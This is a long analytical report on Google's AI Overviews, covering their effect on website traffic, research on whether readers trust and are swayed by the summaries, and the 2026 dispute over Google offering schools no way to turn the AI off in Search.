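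The claim that total clicks stayed stable is harder to test, and it could well be true. Total clicks can stay the same while each search produces fewer, if people search more. In March 2025, about 18% of the Pew panel's searches had an Overview. If Overviews reduced clicks on those searches by 38%, and those searches would otherwise have led to about as many clicks as other searches, total clicks would have fallen by only about 7%. A year's growth in searching might offset that. Reid's comparison also starts in the summer of 2024, after Google launched Overviews in the United States, so it would partly miss the effect of the launch.

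Overviews could be harming websites even if total clicks stayed stable. Measuring their effect requires comparing today's clicks with the number there would have been without Overviews, rather than with last year's number. If searches grew by 10% and clicks stayed flat, websites would get fewer visits than if people had kept clicking at the old rate.

A stable total can also hide large losses for particular websites. Reid acknowledges that some sites are losing traffic while others gain, and names forums, videos and podcasts among the kinds of content people increasingly want. Publishers have reported some steep falls:

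- Xu and colleagues cite a survey by the trade group Digital Content Next, in which the median publisher's visits from Google Search were down 10% on the year before, over eight weeks in mid-2025.
- CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) gives an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that search traffic worldwide had fallen 15% in a year.
- Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, reports the largest drop, at a single media company.

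These figures suggest a substantial change, but they don't isolate the effect of Overviews. Traffic can also fall because Google changes its rankings, readers lose interest in particular sites, or people take some questions to chatbots instead. Publishers with large losses also have more reason to announce them. The experiment is much better evidence that Overviews cause some of the decline, while the publishers' figures give a better idea of the size of the total decline.

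### What two weeks on a desktop can't show

Agarwal and Sen's participants were Americans using Chrome on desktop computers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Overviews prevent more or fewer clicks on phones. An Overview can fill most of a phone's screen, which might prevent more clicks. But people also search for different things on phones, such as nearby shops, and those searches may not trigger an Overview.

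Habits could also change over a longer period. In the interview with Seufert, Sen said people might learn to scroll past Overviews, as many have learned to ignore banner ads, which would reduce the loss of clicks. Or they might get used to having answers written for them and move on to AI Mode, which would increase the loss. The effect doesn't seem to wear off within a few weeks, since it was much the same after the swap and about 60% of participants kept the extension after their final payment. But a few weeks is a short time compared with how long people have been using Google.

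The participants were 38 years old on average, and many probably learned to search when Google showed mostly links. When the Overviews disappeared, they went back to clicking results, which they already knew how to do. A 12-year-old who has had Overviews for most of their time searching might open the links just as readily or might ask a chatbot instead, and an experiment on adults can't show which.

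Google has also changed the results page since the experiment ended in February 2026. An Overview now leads directly into AI Mode, and Agarwal said in the same interview that Google was trying out more prominent links in its summaries. The path into AI Mode would probably reduce visits to other websites and more prominent links would probably increase them, but there is no comparable experiment on the new design.

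## Do people believe the summaries, and do the summaries change what they think or learn?

In surveys, about half the people who have seen AI summaries trust them at least somewhat, but hardly anyone trusts them a lot. In experiments, a summary can shift people's opinions without giving them any new information, and many people accept wrong answers.

### What people say about trust

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes a survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Of those who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who trusted it a lot, while 46% had little or no trust. A larger share, 72%, found the summaries at least somewhat useful. A summary can be a good place to start even if the reader isn't sure it is right.

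In June and July 2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US for the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research center. The resulting *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 54% had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Half of those people said they trusted such answers "somewhat" or "strongly".

The two surveys agree less than they seem to, because they report very different levels of distrust. The Reuters Institute let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted the answers, and between a quarter and a third did. That leaves at most about 25% who distrusted them, compared with Pew's 46%. Many people probably have no firm opinion, and whether a survey counts them as skeptics depends on the choices it offers.

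Surveys also differ in how they ask about reading the summaries. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether they "ever read" AI summaries at the top of search results. Sixty percent said yes, which could mean they had read only one, while 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. Morning Consult (2025) asked 2,208 US adults about their typical search and found that 10% always relied on the summary alone. Another 18% usually used the summary but sometimes scrolled further, and 31% used the summary and scrolled further about equally often.

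People can use AI summaries without wanting them by default. In a February 2025 survey of 1,167 US adults, YouGov's *Should AI-generated search summaries replace traditional search?* found that 21% thought they should be the default way to present results. Among young men in cities, 51% did.

Some people have decided against AI answers but get them anyway. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 51% of adults never used chatbots, and 45% of those people, or about 23% of all American adults, named distrust of the information as a major reason. They can avoid ChatGPT by not opening it, but they need a workaround to avoid Google's summaries.

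### Why stated trust and behavior differ

People say they check sources much more often than they seem to. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources. If those people clicked even half the time, and searched as much as everyone else, they alone would click a source in about 17% of all visits. Chapekis and colleagues recorded real browsing and found clicks on cited sources in about 1% of visits.

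The gap between the Reuters Institute's figures and web-tracking data is so large that it is hard to accept the institute's view that the two are broadly in line. Some people may have counted clicks on the ordinary results under the summary. People may also overstate how often they check sources because checking sounds responsible, or because the few times they checked are easier to remember than the many times they didn't.

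Figures on how often people check sources can also look contradictory because they describe different groups. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey on news, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often clicked through to the original news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives the figure as 4%, but that is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news. Both numbers can be right if about one in ten people surveyed uses chatbots for news.

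Some people don't know whether they have read an AI summary. In the six-country survey, 19% couldn't say whether they had seen one in the past week. In France, 29% said they had, although Google had not launched Overviews there. These respondents may have used another search engine or mistaken an older feature, such as a featured snippet, for AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 3% named search engines, even though more of them read summaries than used chatbots.

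People can also distrust an answer and still not click through to a source. In their browser experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no difference in lost clicks between people with more and less trust in AI-generated information. One person told the Reuters Institute that the answers were fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for". An approximate answer is enough for someone who wants to know how long a film is. Others said they checked the answers elsewhere, particularly on subjects like health and politics.

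### Can a summary change someone's opinion?

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,004 US adults. Each person browsed a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

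Most of the pages also had a summary of about 100 words, either at the top or in the middle. The language model GPT-4o wrote it from the same 12 results, so it added no facts to the page. The researchers instructed the model to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 people saw the results without a summary.

Afterward, participants used six-point scales to rate how good, beneficial and wise the practice was, how likely they were to do it themselves, and how much they supported a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table shows how far each group's average moved toward the summary's position, compared with the control group.

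| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the practice | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to do it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Attitudes shifted modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put the average reader of a benefits-only summary above roughly 60% of the control group. But people spent less than five minutes on the whole study, and Google shows summaries to billions of people. People who read opposite summaries of the same 12 results ended up about 0.77 points apart.

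The evidence is weaker for intentions and policy, where only the harms-only summaries had a clear effect. The difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that warnings persuade people more than reassurance does.

Summaries that mentioned only harms changed attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries that mentioned only benefits, the difference was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. Moving Overviews down the page might therefore weaken their influence, but would not eliminate it.

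People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. With each extra point of trust on a six-point scale, the effect of a benefits-only summary on attitudes grew by 0.25 points. Among people with below-average or middling trust (up to about 3.4), these summaries had no clear effect on attitudes. Trust also strengthened the effect of harms-only summaries on intentions and policy views, but not on attitudes, so distrusting AI only partly protected people. However, the researchers asked about trust after people had seen the page, so a convincing summary could have raised their trust.

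Benefits-only summaries also had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, which is worrying because people often search for things they know little about.

The experiment shows that a slanted summary can change opinions, but it didn't measure how often Google's summaries are slanted. A real Overview about raw milk might well cover both sides. Participants also couldn't click the results, whose web addresses were invented, and they hadn't chosen the topic. Someone who wants to know whether raw milk is safe for a baby would probably read more carefully. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterward, so the shift may fade.

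Search results could influence opinions long before AI summaries existed. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which highly ranked viewpoints shifted people's attitudes, often without their noticing, and especially if they had no strong opinion. Direct answers at the top of the page, such as featured snippets, also swayed people's judgments and discouraged them from exploring other results. AI summaries may be persuasive for much the same reasons, but a language model can also combine the results into a case for either side.

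### Do citations protect readers?

Citations are supposed to let readers check a summary. They also make people trust it more, whether or not anyone checks.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers date from January 2024, when the feature was still experimental. The researchers varied the presentation of the answers but not their wording. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

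| Presentation | Change in trust, compared with a plain AI answer |
| --- | --- |
| Links to sources | +0.09 |
| The style of an ordinary featured snippet | +0.04 |
| A note on how many users found AI answers on the topic helpful | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| An explanation of how the AI works | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Colored highlighting of more and less certain claims | −0.16 |

The study's claim that people trust AI search less than traditional search is based on the 0.04 in the second row, which is tiny and didn't hold up in one of the robustness checks. The effect of links is more reliable but also small, and links raised trust more among people without a college degree.

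The best-known result is that links raised trust even when they were wrong. For people who saw links, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of three of the seven answers with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page, depending on the question. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance.

This result shows that people mostly didn't notice a bad link, not that they noticed it and trusted the answer anyway. The other links in each answer still worked, so most people would have had to click the bad one to notice a problem. The margin of error also allows for a drop of about 0.05, roughly half of what the links had added.

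In one of the real answers, about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight *deflation*. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so the mistake was visible from the source's title. Adding links still clearly raised trust in this answer, which happened on only three questions.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 participants each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate the answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, every citation was irrelevant because it came from someone else's question. People rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, even when the citations were irrelevant, although valid citations raised ratings more. Five citations didn't raise ratings any more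 than one did.

Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address, which is easier than opening the page and finding the relevant sentence. The answers came from a chatbot on a plain website, but the result should apply fairly well to Overviews, whose links people open even less often.

People who checked tended to trust the answer less, which makes sense if doubt makes people check. But in a Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI answers said they regularly clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Li and Aral also found that people with more trust clicked more. Perhaps many people click a citation to read more about something they already believe. If so, people check the summaries even less than the small number of clicks on Overview sources suggests.

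Citations can still protect readers indirectly, because journalists and researchers use them to find errors, and Google may fix errors that become public. But readers who don't open the links have little reason to trust a summary more because it has citations. In Agnoli and colleagues' study of health questions, summaries with sources scored about the same as summaries without them.

### What happens when the answer is wrong?

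Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and choosing between two cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool that answered in prose and was built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

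Each person made five choices. The researchers picked the last pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. It often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

People with the AI tool asked fewer questions and enjoyed the task more. They also finished faster, and Aral and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the time by about half. When the tool was right, people chose about as well as those using ordinary search. When it was wrong, many relied on it and chose the wrong car. People probably both saved time and made mistakes because they didn't look up the numbers themselves.

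In a second experiment, the researchers colored parts of the answer to warn people that the information might be wrong. People spotted substantially more errors and made better choices, with little change in most other measures. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowers trust, but this experiment suggests that lower trust can be a good result if people become suspicious of the sentences that are wrong. A company that wants people to trust its search engine still has little reason to welcome that result.

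The car experiment's results don't fully apply to Overviews. The AI group had no ordinary search results, while people reading an Overview can see other headlines below it, one of which may contradict it. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but that could make people less watchful for the ones that remain.

*Can You Tell Me?* comes closer to real search. Bink and colleagues built a working search page and gave each of 261 people one medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Some people saw ten ordinary links. Others also saw an AI Overview above the links. The researchers programmed this overview to give the wrong answer if someone searched for the medical question directly. Everyone could open the results and search again.

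People gave fewer correct answers with the incorrect Overview, as in earlier studies of featured snippets. This is weak evidence at best, because the researchers designed the experiment to test something else. A third group had the same incorrect Overview and a chatbot that coached them in checking sources without giving them the answer. People engaged with the coach and thought about its questions, but it didn't significantly improve their answers. Chatting took time away from reading the results, and some people just wanted an answer. Teaching people to evaluate sources may still help over a longer period, but a coach on the results page doesn't seem to help right away.

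*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, a 2026 experiment, found a similar problem when people used an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. A helpful assistant made them more accurate, especially with long videos. But when the researchers made it deceptive, people typically accepted its answers and their accuracy fell considerably. Checking an answer about a long video means watching it, which may be harder than checking an AI Overview.

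### Do people learn less from a summary?

Summaries may be better for finding an answer than for learning about a subject. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Participants learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either AI-written answers or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for someone else.

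Participants who had used AI felt they had learned less, and they wrote shorter, less original advice that other people were less likely to want to follow. The pattern was similar when both groups got the same core facts. The researchers' explanation is that people who work through several links, unlike those who read a summary, have to decide for themselves what matters and how it fits together.

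Written advice is a reasonable test of how well someone has thought about a subject, but not of what they remember. Other research is more favorable to summaries. Bink and colleagues describe a study in which people who used generative AI alongside ordinary search learned more, at least right after the task, and interacted less with the search results. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite research from 1980 in which people remembered more from a summary than from the full text. Perhaps summaries help people pick up the main facts, while reading several sources helps them form their own understanding. If so, a pupil studying for a quiz might need a different results page from one writing an essay.

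Summaries may not save much mental effort either. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which people found Google's Overviews useful, but their mental workload was no lower. This fits with the browser experiment, where people were just as satisfied without the summaries.

Aral and colleagues describe older experiments in which people using a conversational AI asked for and read a narrower range of views than people using ordinary search. An AI with its own opinions tended to reinforce what people already thought. Those experiments depended on a conversation in which people chose the next question, so they apply more to AI Mode than to a single Overview. But Aral and colleagues also found that the text of AI results was less varied than that of traditional results in every category of search they examined.

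### Does trust track accuracy?

On average, people don't seem wildly overconfident in AI summaries, and many are arguably too suspicious. Only 6% of Americans who have seen the summaries trust them a lot, although AI Overviews answered roughly nine in ten factual questions correctly in tests.

The average level of trust matters less than whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, so general skepticism helps only if it leads them to check. Suppose someone reads 100 summaries, of which 90 are right. If they believe them all, they end up with 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. If they believe a random half, they end up on average with 45 true beliefs and 5 false ones. They hold fewer false beliefs, but the share that is false is still 10%, and they have rejected 45 correct answers.

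There is some evidence that people can tell the difference, such as the lower ratings for answers with random citations, but most of it suggests they can't. People trusted the inflation answer more because it had links, and chose the wrong car after using the AI tool. Xu, Dash and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the summary they had read. The benefits-only and harms-only versions got similar ratings, although each left out the third of the results on the page that argued the opposite.

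Trust also varies with factors unrelated to whether a particular answer is right, such as income. Among Americans in Pew Research Center's survey who had seen summaries, 63% of those with upper incomes had at least some trust in them, compared with 50% of those with lower incomes.

None of these experiments showed people a large set of real Overviews, some right and some wrong, and measured how much they believed each one. It is therefore hard to quantify how closely trust matches accuracy, though the match is probably poor when readers don't know the subject. A cellist might notice an error in an Overview about Yo-Yo Ma, but most people who look up a fact about him do so because they don't know it.

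## Why does Google offer no off switch, and can the summaries be separated from search?

Google says it can't offer Search without AI because AI has become part of how Search works. That is true of the systems that rank pages, which have used machine learning for years. It is much less convincing for AI Overviews, because Google leaves them off a large share of results pages every day. The disagreement became a public dispute in November 2026, when American schools learned that they would have to accept AI answers or do without Google Search.

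### Google's case for having no switch

Google gives its reasons in various help pages, interviews and announcements. The main one is that an Overview is an ordinary feature of the results page, like a featured snippet or a knowledge panel, and Google has no off switch for those either. According to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*, Google announced at I/O 2026 that "Google Search is now AI Search". If so, Search without AI is an old version of the product, and software companies rarely keep old versions running for people who prefer them.

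Google also argues that generated answers do some jobs better than links. In May, it told TechRadar that its new search box helps people write long questions, "where an AI response is likely the most helpful". In August, *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026), a post on Google's blog, recommended AI in Search to students for learning new concepts and organizing their study sessions. In an example from *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026), pupils who search for "mitochondria" see an Overview with a diagram and a list of key functions, citing Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica. Plenty of pupils would find that useful.

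Another reason is the popularity of the summaries. Google says 2.5 billion people use Overviews each month, and Liz Reid has said that people search more when they get them. Anyone who wants only links can select the Web filter.

The work of maintaining an off switch may be a better argument against offering one than any of these, though Google hasn't stressed it. Google would have to keep the switch working through every redesign, on phones and computers and in more than 90 languages, even if hardly anyone used it.

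Most of these are good reasons to show summaries by default, but weaker reasons to refuse an off switch to someone who has tried the summaries and doesn't want them. A school district also seems unlikely to ban knowledge panels, which weakens the comparison between them and AI summaries.

### What critics think the reasons are

Google's critics suspect that it offers no off switch for commercial reasons. Google hasn't published any record of how it made the decision, so the critics are inferring its motives from what it stands to gain.

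One explanation is competition with chatbots. Bloomberg describes the new search box as part of a multibillion-dollar campaign to expand Google's influence in the age of AI. TechRadar put ChatGPT's share of the search market at less than 25% by one measure and Google's at around 80%, and concluded that Google had no choice but to put AI deep into Search. Competition is a good explanation for why Google built Overviews but a weaker one for the missing switch, because someone looking for a way to turn AI off is unlikely to leave Google for ChatGPT.

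Another possible reason is the user figures that Google reports to investors. With a switch, those figures would depend on how many people chose to keep Overviews. If 300 million people turned them off, Google would have to publish a lower number or explain why it still counted those people. Schools alone couldn't lower the figures much. Google Classroom, the company's software for setting and collecting schoolwork, has 150 million users worldwide, which is 6% of 2.5 billion. Even if all of them lost Overviews at school, many would still see them at home.

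The idea that Google offers no off switch in order to protect its ad revenue has little support so far. In Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, removing Overviews had no measurable effect on ad clicks, and ads inside the summaries were very rare in late 2025. A switch would probably cost Google little ad revenue today, though Google may expect the summaries to earn much more later.

José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, suggested to Fortune that Google was integrating AI everywhere partly to cut its internal costs (Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). One product is usually cheaper to maintain than two. But Google also pays for the computing behind every summary and would save that money whenever someone opted out, so it isn't clear whether an off switch would raise or lower its total costs.

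The most serious charge is that Google can refuse because its customers have trouble leaving. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency, wrote that Google was using its "search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI" (Ortutay (2026), in *Google will block search access for schools that ban AI use*). Google is by far the largest supplier of classroom technology in the United States. Rogelberg reports that its cheap Chromebook laptops made up more than half of the devices going to classrooms by 2017.

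Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks Google wants pupils to form a lifelong attachment to its brand. An internal Google presentation from November 2020 provides some evidence for this in a line about early exposure: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson said the documents mischaracterized the company's work. The presentation also predates AI Overviews, so it is evidence of why Google values schools in general, not of why it refuses to offer an off switch for the summaries.

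The market-power argument is stronger for Google's laptops, documents and homework system than for its search engine, because a district can change search engines quickly but would need years to replace the rest. Google hasn't threatened to take those other products away. A district that refuses AI would lose Search and the Gemini tools but keep Classroom and its Chromebooks. Google still has an unusual kind of power over schools, because it designs the controls that administrators use and so decides which features they can turn off.

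### How Gemini reached the classroom

In June 2026, Google announced that it would make its Gemini chatbot available to students of all ages in Classroom. Until then, Ortutay reports, schools could turn it on only for students aged 18 or older. The change took effect in August for many students from kindergarten through high school.

Google's notice to administrators described the Gemini tab as "On by default for teachers and students of all ages". If a school had already turned off Gemini in Classroom for students, it stayed off. Google defended the change by pointing out that schools had received notice in June and could turn Gemini off at any time, according to Education Week (2026). Google also argued that the tab kept students' work with Gemini tied to their course materials.

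Schools had an institutional opt-out from the chatbot, though someone had to activate it, but they had nothing similar for Search. Common Sense Media said in August that no parent, administrator or student could turn off the version of Gemini built into Google Search. In July it had given Google's AI search features its worst rating, partly because AI Mode produced full answers to all 180 homework assignments in its test. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reports that the group advised students to stop using Google's AI Search until schools could disable the AI.

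Common Sense Media (2026) notes that a school could block Search as a whole, either by blocking google.com or by disabling Search on its Chromebooks, although the second method still let pupils reach it through the browser. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reviewed the controls Google documents for children's accounts and found none that removed the AI but kept the ordinary results. So even if a school blocked the Gemini app, its pupils would still get answers from a Gemini model whenever they searched.

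This became awkward in September, when the two largest school districts in the country announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI. New York City's applies through eighth grade. Los Angeles barred all its students from using AI on school devices. Both districts wanted the year to write policies.

Los Angeles had also blocked AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year, but left it on for staff. It hadn't yet removed AI Overviews, so students could still get AI summaries when they searched, even though their laptops were supposed to be free of generative AI.

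### The announcement of November 3

On November 3, Google reversed the August default. According to a blog post quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026), Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search would all be "entirely off for K-12 student accounts" until administrators turned them on. The change is due early in 2027. Google said it acted after surveying administrators and teachers (CBS News, *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools*, 2026).

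Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told the New York Times that schools couldn't have Search without AI, which the post hadn't spelled out. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," he said, and students whose schools ban AI "will not have access to Search". They will see a message from their school saying that it isn't available (McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*). Some pupils will presumably blame the school, although it was Google that decided not to offer Search without AI.

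Ortutay explains that administrators will control each product separately. A school can refuse the Gemini chatbot and still turn on Search, but Search then comes with AI Overviews and AI Mode. The first reports made this condition sound broader than it is. ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (2026) said students would lose Search unless their schools gave them access to AI tools, which could be taken to mean that a school has to accept Gemini too.

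Google's reply to the criticism was that schools were getting "more choice, not less". This is easier to judge one product at a time.

| What a school might want | Before the change | From early 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Gemini chatbot | On by default in Classroom, and schools can turn it off | Off by default, and schools can turn it on |
| Search with AI answers | Available unless the school blocks Search | Off by default, and schools can turn it on |
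| Search without AI answers | No Google setting | No Google setting |

The announcement gives schools a more cautious default for Gemini, so a district that does nothing will no longer get a chatbot in its classrooms. Schools could already choose to have all of Search or none of it. The announcement makes that choice more formal and changes the default.

Politicians objected within days. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of trying "to use its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion", and Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Google cared more about getting Gemini into schools than about helping students, Tangermann reports. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called it a cynical attempt to hold districts "hostage" and said it was no coincidence that it came so soon after the two largest districts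 had restricted AI (Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

The timing fits both Gonez's explanation and Google's. The August launch had caused an outcry, and a company responding to it would also have acted in the autumn and turned Gemini off by default. But Google's explanation doesn't cover Search. It is hard to see why teachers who were worried about AI would have asked Google to take away the search engine.

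Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off AI features "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole", according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*. The signers complained that press reports made Google look as if it was punishing schools.

### Guided Learning instead of an AI-free version

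Google's alternative for schools is Guided Learning, a different kind of AI answer. When Search detects that a student wants certain types of homework help, Guided Learning is supposed to prompt the student to think through the problem step by step instead of giving a solution. Schwartz quotes Google's examples of a student who pastes in a complex physics problem or asks for help writing a book report. Google planned a pilot in selected American schools from late November and said it would expand the pilot to other districts in the following months.

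This is a reasonable response to the complaint that AI Mode does children's homework for them. How well it works depends on whether Google can recognize homework, since a pupil can split an assignment into small factual questions that look like ordinary searches. There is also some reason to doubt the teaching method, because the coaching chatbot that Bink and colleagues tested didn't significantly improve people's answers. That chatbot was for adults with a medical question, though, and a tool for schoolwork could do better.

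Guided Learning doesn't help a district that objects to generative AI itself, because a language model still writes the prompts. It also doesn't help a teacher who wants pupils to practice choosing between sources, because they need the list of links for that, and an AI tutor above the list still distracts from it.

Districts write their own rules, so a district could avoid the conflict by exempting search summaries from its ban. But pupils could then use the search box to get much of what the ban was meant to keep from them.

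### How districts removed the summaries themselves

Los Angeles schools found another way to remove AI Overviews. Several members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parents' group that wants less technology in classrooms, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday, November 13. By Monday, the summaries no longer appeared on student devices.

The Los Angeles school district did not announce that it had suspended the summaries, and this became widely known only when Ortutay and colleagues reported it on November 27. The parents' group had found out by asking families to film their children's screens. With half a million students, Los Angeles is the largest district to have removed the summaries. It called the suspension temporary and said it wanted students' experiences to be "age-appropriate and safe".

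The district hasn't explained its method in detail. Merod says it reportedly used a third-party app, likely because Google offers no setting to remove the summaries. Fairfax County in Virginia developed its own plug-ins to remove them from Google's results. By December the resistance had spread to Chicago, and software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround, according to Altavena.

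These tools let schools opt out of the summaries, but the opt-out isn't secure. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) points out that the tools depend on how Google structures its results pages. If a redesign broke the one in Los Angeles, half a million students could start seeing the summaries again at once.

The tools also move the work from Google to the schools. Fairfax could develop its own plug-ins, but a small rural district may have one person looking after all its computers and would have to buy a tool. A district that buys one also trusts another company with what children search for. Schools could avoid most of these problems if Google offered one setting to turn the summaries off.

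Under the new policy, a district could presumably turn Search on in 2027 and keep removing the summaries with its own software. Google hasn't said whether it would object. If it doesn't, the ultimatum may matter less than it seemed to in November, at least for districts that can afford the software.

The Los Angeles school district could also switch to another search engine. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the board's committee, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." Golin recommends that all schools do something similar and use the opportunity to teach research "beyond search and click". Switching may well be practical for search alone, since DuckDuckGo already offers an address with the AI features off. The district would have to test whether the results are good enough for half a million students.

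An institutional opt-out also has a drawback for pupils. Bridie Lee, a leader of the parents' group, said the missing Overviews were "the talk of the playground". Some of those children had probably found the summaries helpful, and nobody had asked them. Schools often make such decisions, for example when they filter websites, but this is different from letting each person choose. The control also applies only to the school's own devices, so pupils can still get Overviews on their phones.

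### What "deeply integrated" could mean

The Los Angeles school district showed that pupils can use Google's results page without the AI summary. Its filter works on a page that Google's systems have already produced, so this doesn't show that the search engine can run without AI. TechSpot's headline goes further, saying that Los Angeles separated AI from Search after Google had said it couldn't be done.

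Those systems do depend on AI. Google has used machine learning to help rank results since at least 2015, when it disclosed a system called RankBrain. In 2019 it added BERT, an early language model that helps it interpret queries. Removing all of this AI might be very difficult and would almost certainly make the results worse. If Phillips meant that Google can't take AI out of ranking, the claim is believable.

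Schools are instead asking for Google Search as it was in about 2024, according to Ortutay and colleagues. It already used RankBrain and BERT then, and hardly anyone wanted those banned from classrooms. The dispute is about text that a model writes for pupils to read.

There is good evidence that Google can leave AI Overviews out of its search results. About half of the ordinary queries that Grossman and colleagues tested got no Overview, and Hu and colleagues found that Google can drop a summary even after writing it. In 2025, people in France could use Google Search without Overviews.

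To give schools an off switch, Google would need one more check when it decides whether to show an Overview, which is whether the account belongs to a student whose school has opted out. Google already applies similar rules to accounts. Administrators can enforce SafeSearch, which filters explicit images and text, for every student they manage. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes a setting that lets Search adapt its explanations to a student's earlier science queries. Guided Learning will also require Google to recognize student accounts and withhold the answer that other users would get.

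An off switch may not be as "trivially easy" as Tangermann says. Hiding a box is easy, but Google would also have to decide what the switch covers. It would surely cover AI Mode. It's less clear whether it should cover the new search box, which uses AI to suggest ways of wording a question, or AI-generated images that other people have posted on the web. A switch that removed only Overviews would disappoint some of the people asking for one, but a broader switch would take more work and could break more often. Google also joined Overviews to AI Mode in May 2026, so there are now more connections to undo.

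People who opt out could also get a worse product than they remember if Google has stopped improving the older parts of the page because Overviews now serve the same purpose. Google could clear up much of this by explaining which parts of Search would fail without Overviews. So far it has only offered the phrase "deeply integrated", which could describe a technical limit or a product decision, though the evidence fits a product decision much better.

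Google may be more worried about setting a precedent than about the engineering. If a school in Los Angeles could turn the summaries off with a supported setting, the company would find it hard to tell everyone else that this was impossible. This is speculation about Google's motives, but it would explain why the company was willing to have such an unpopular argument about a fairly small group of users.

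### Do people want the summaries, or a switch?

The 2.5 billion figure can't settle this, and a rough calculation shows how hard it is to use Google without being counted. Take the Pew panel's trigger rate of 18%, the lowest of those measured on people's own searches, and someone who makes 20 searches in a month. If each search has the same independent chance of producing an Overview, the chance of seeing at least one is:

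1 − (1 − 0.18)²⁰ ≈ 98%

Even ten searches would give a person an 86% chance of seeing at least one Overview if searches were independent. They aren't, and someone who only types the names of websites might never see one.

Surveys and experiments are better evidence, although they ask different questions of quite different groups.

| Evidence | Who took part | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center survey, August 2025 | 5,153 US adults from a randomly recruited panel | 72% of those who had seen AI summaries found them at least somewhat useful |
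| YouGov survey, February 2025 | 1,167 US adults from an online panel that people volunteer to join | 21% thought AI summaries should be the default |
| Agarwal and Sen's experiment, early 2026 | Paid volunteers using Chrome on a desktop computer | People were about equally satisfied with and without Overviews |
| Google's survey before the November announcement | School administrators and teachers | Schools should control students' access to AI, according to Google |
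| Petition at Google, November 2026 | Hundreds of employees who chose to sign | Schools should be able to turn off AI and keep Search |

Pew's sample is the best of these for describing Americans in general. Its result and YouGov's can both be true, because a person can find the summaries useful and still not want them by default. Opinions may also have changed since the YouGov survey in early 2025, when fewer searches produced Overviews.

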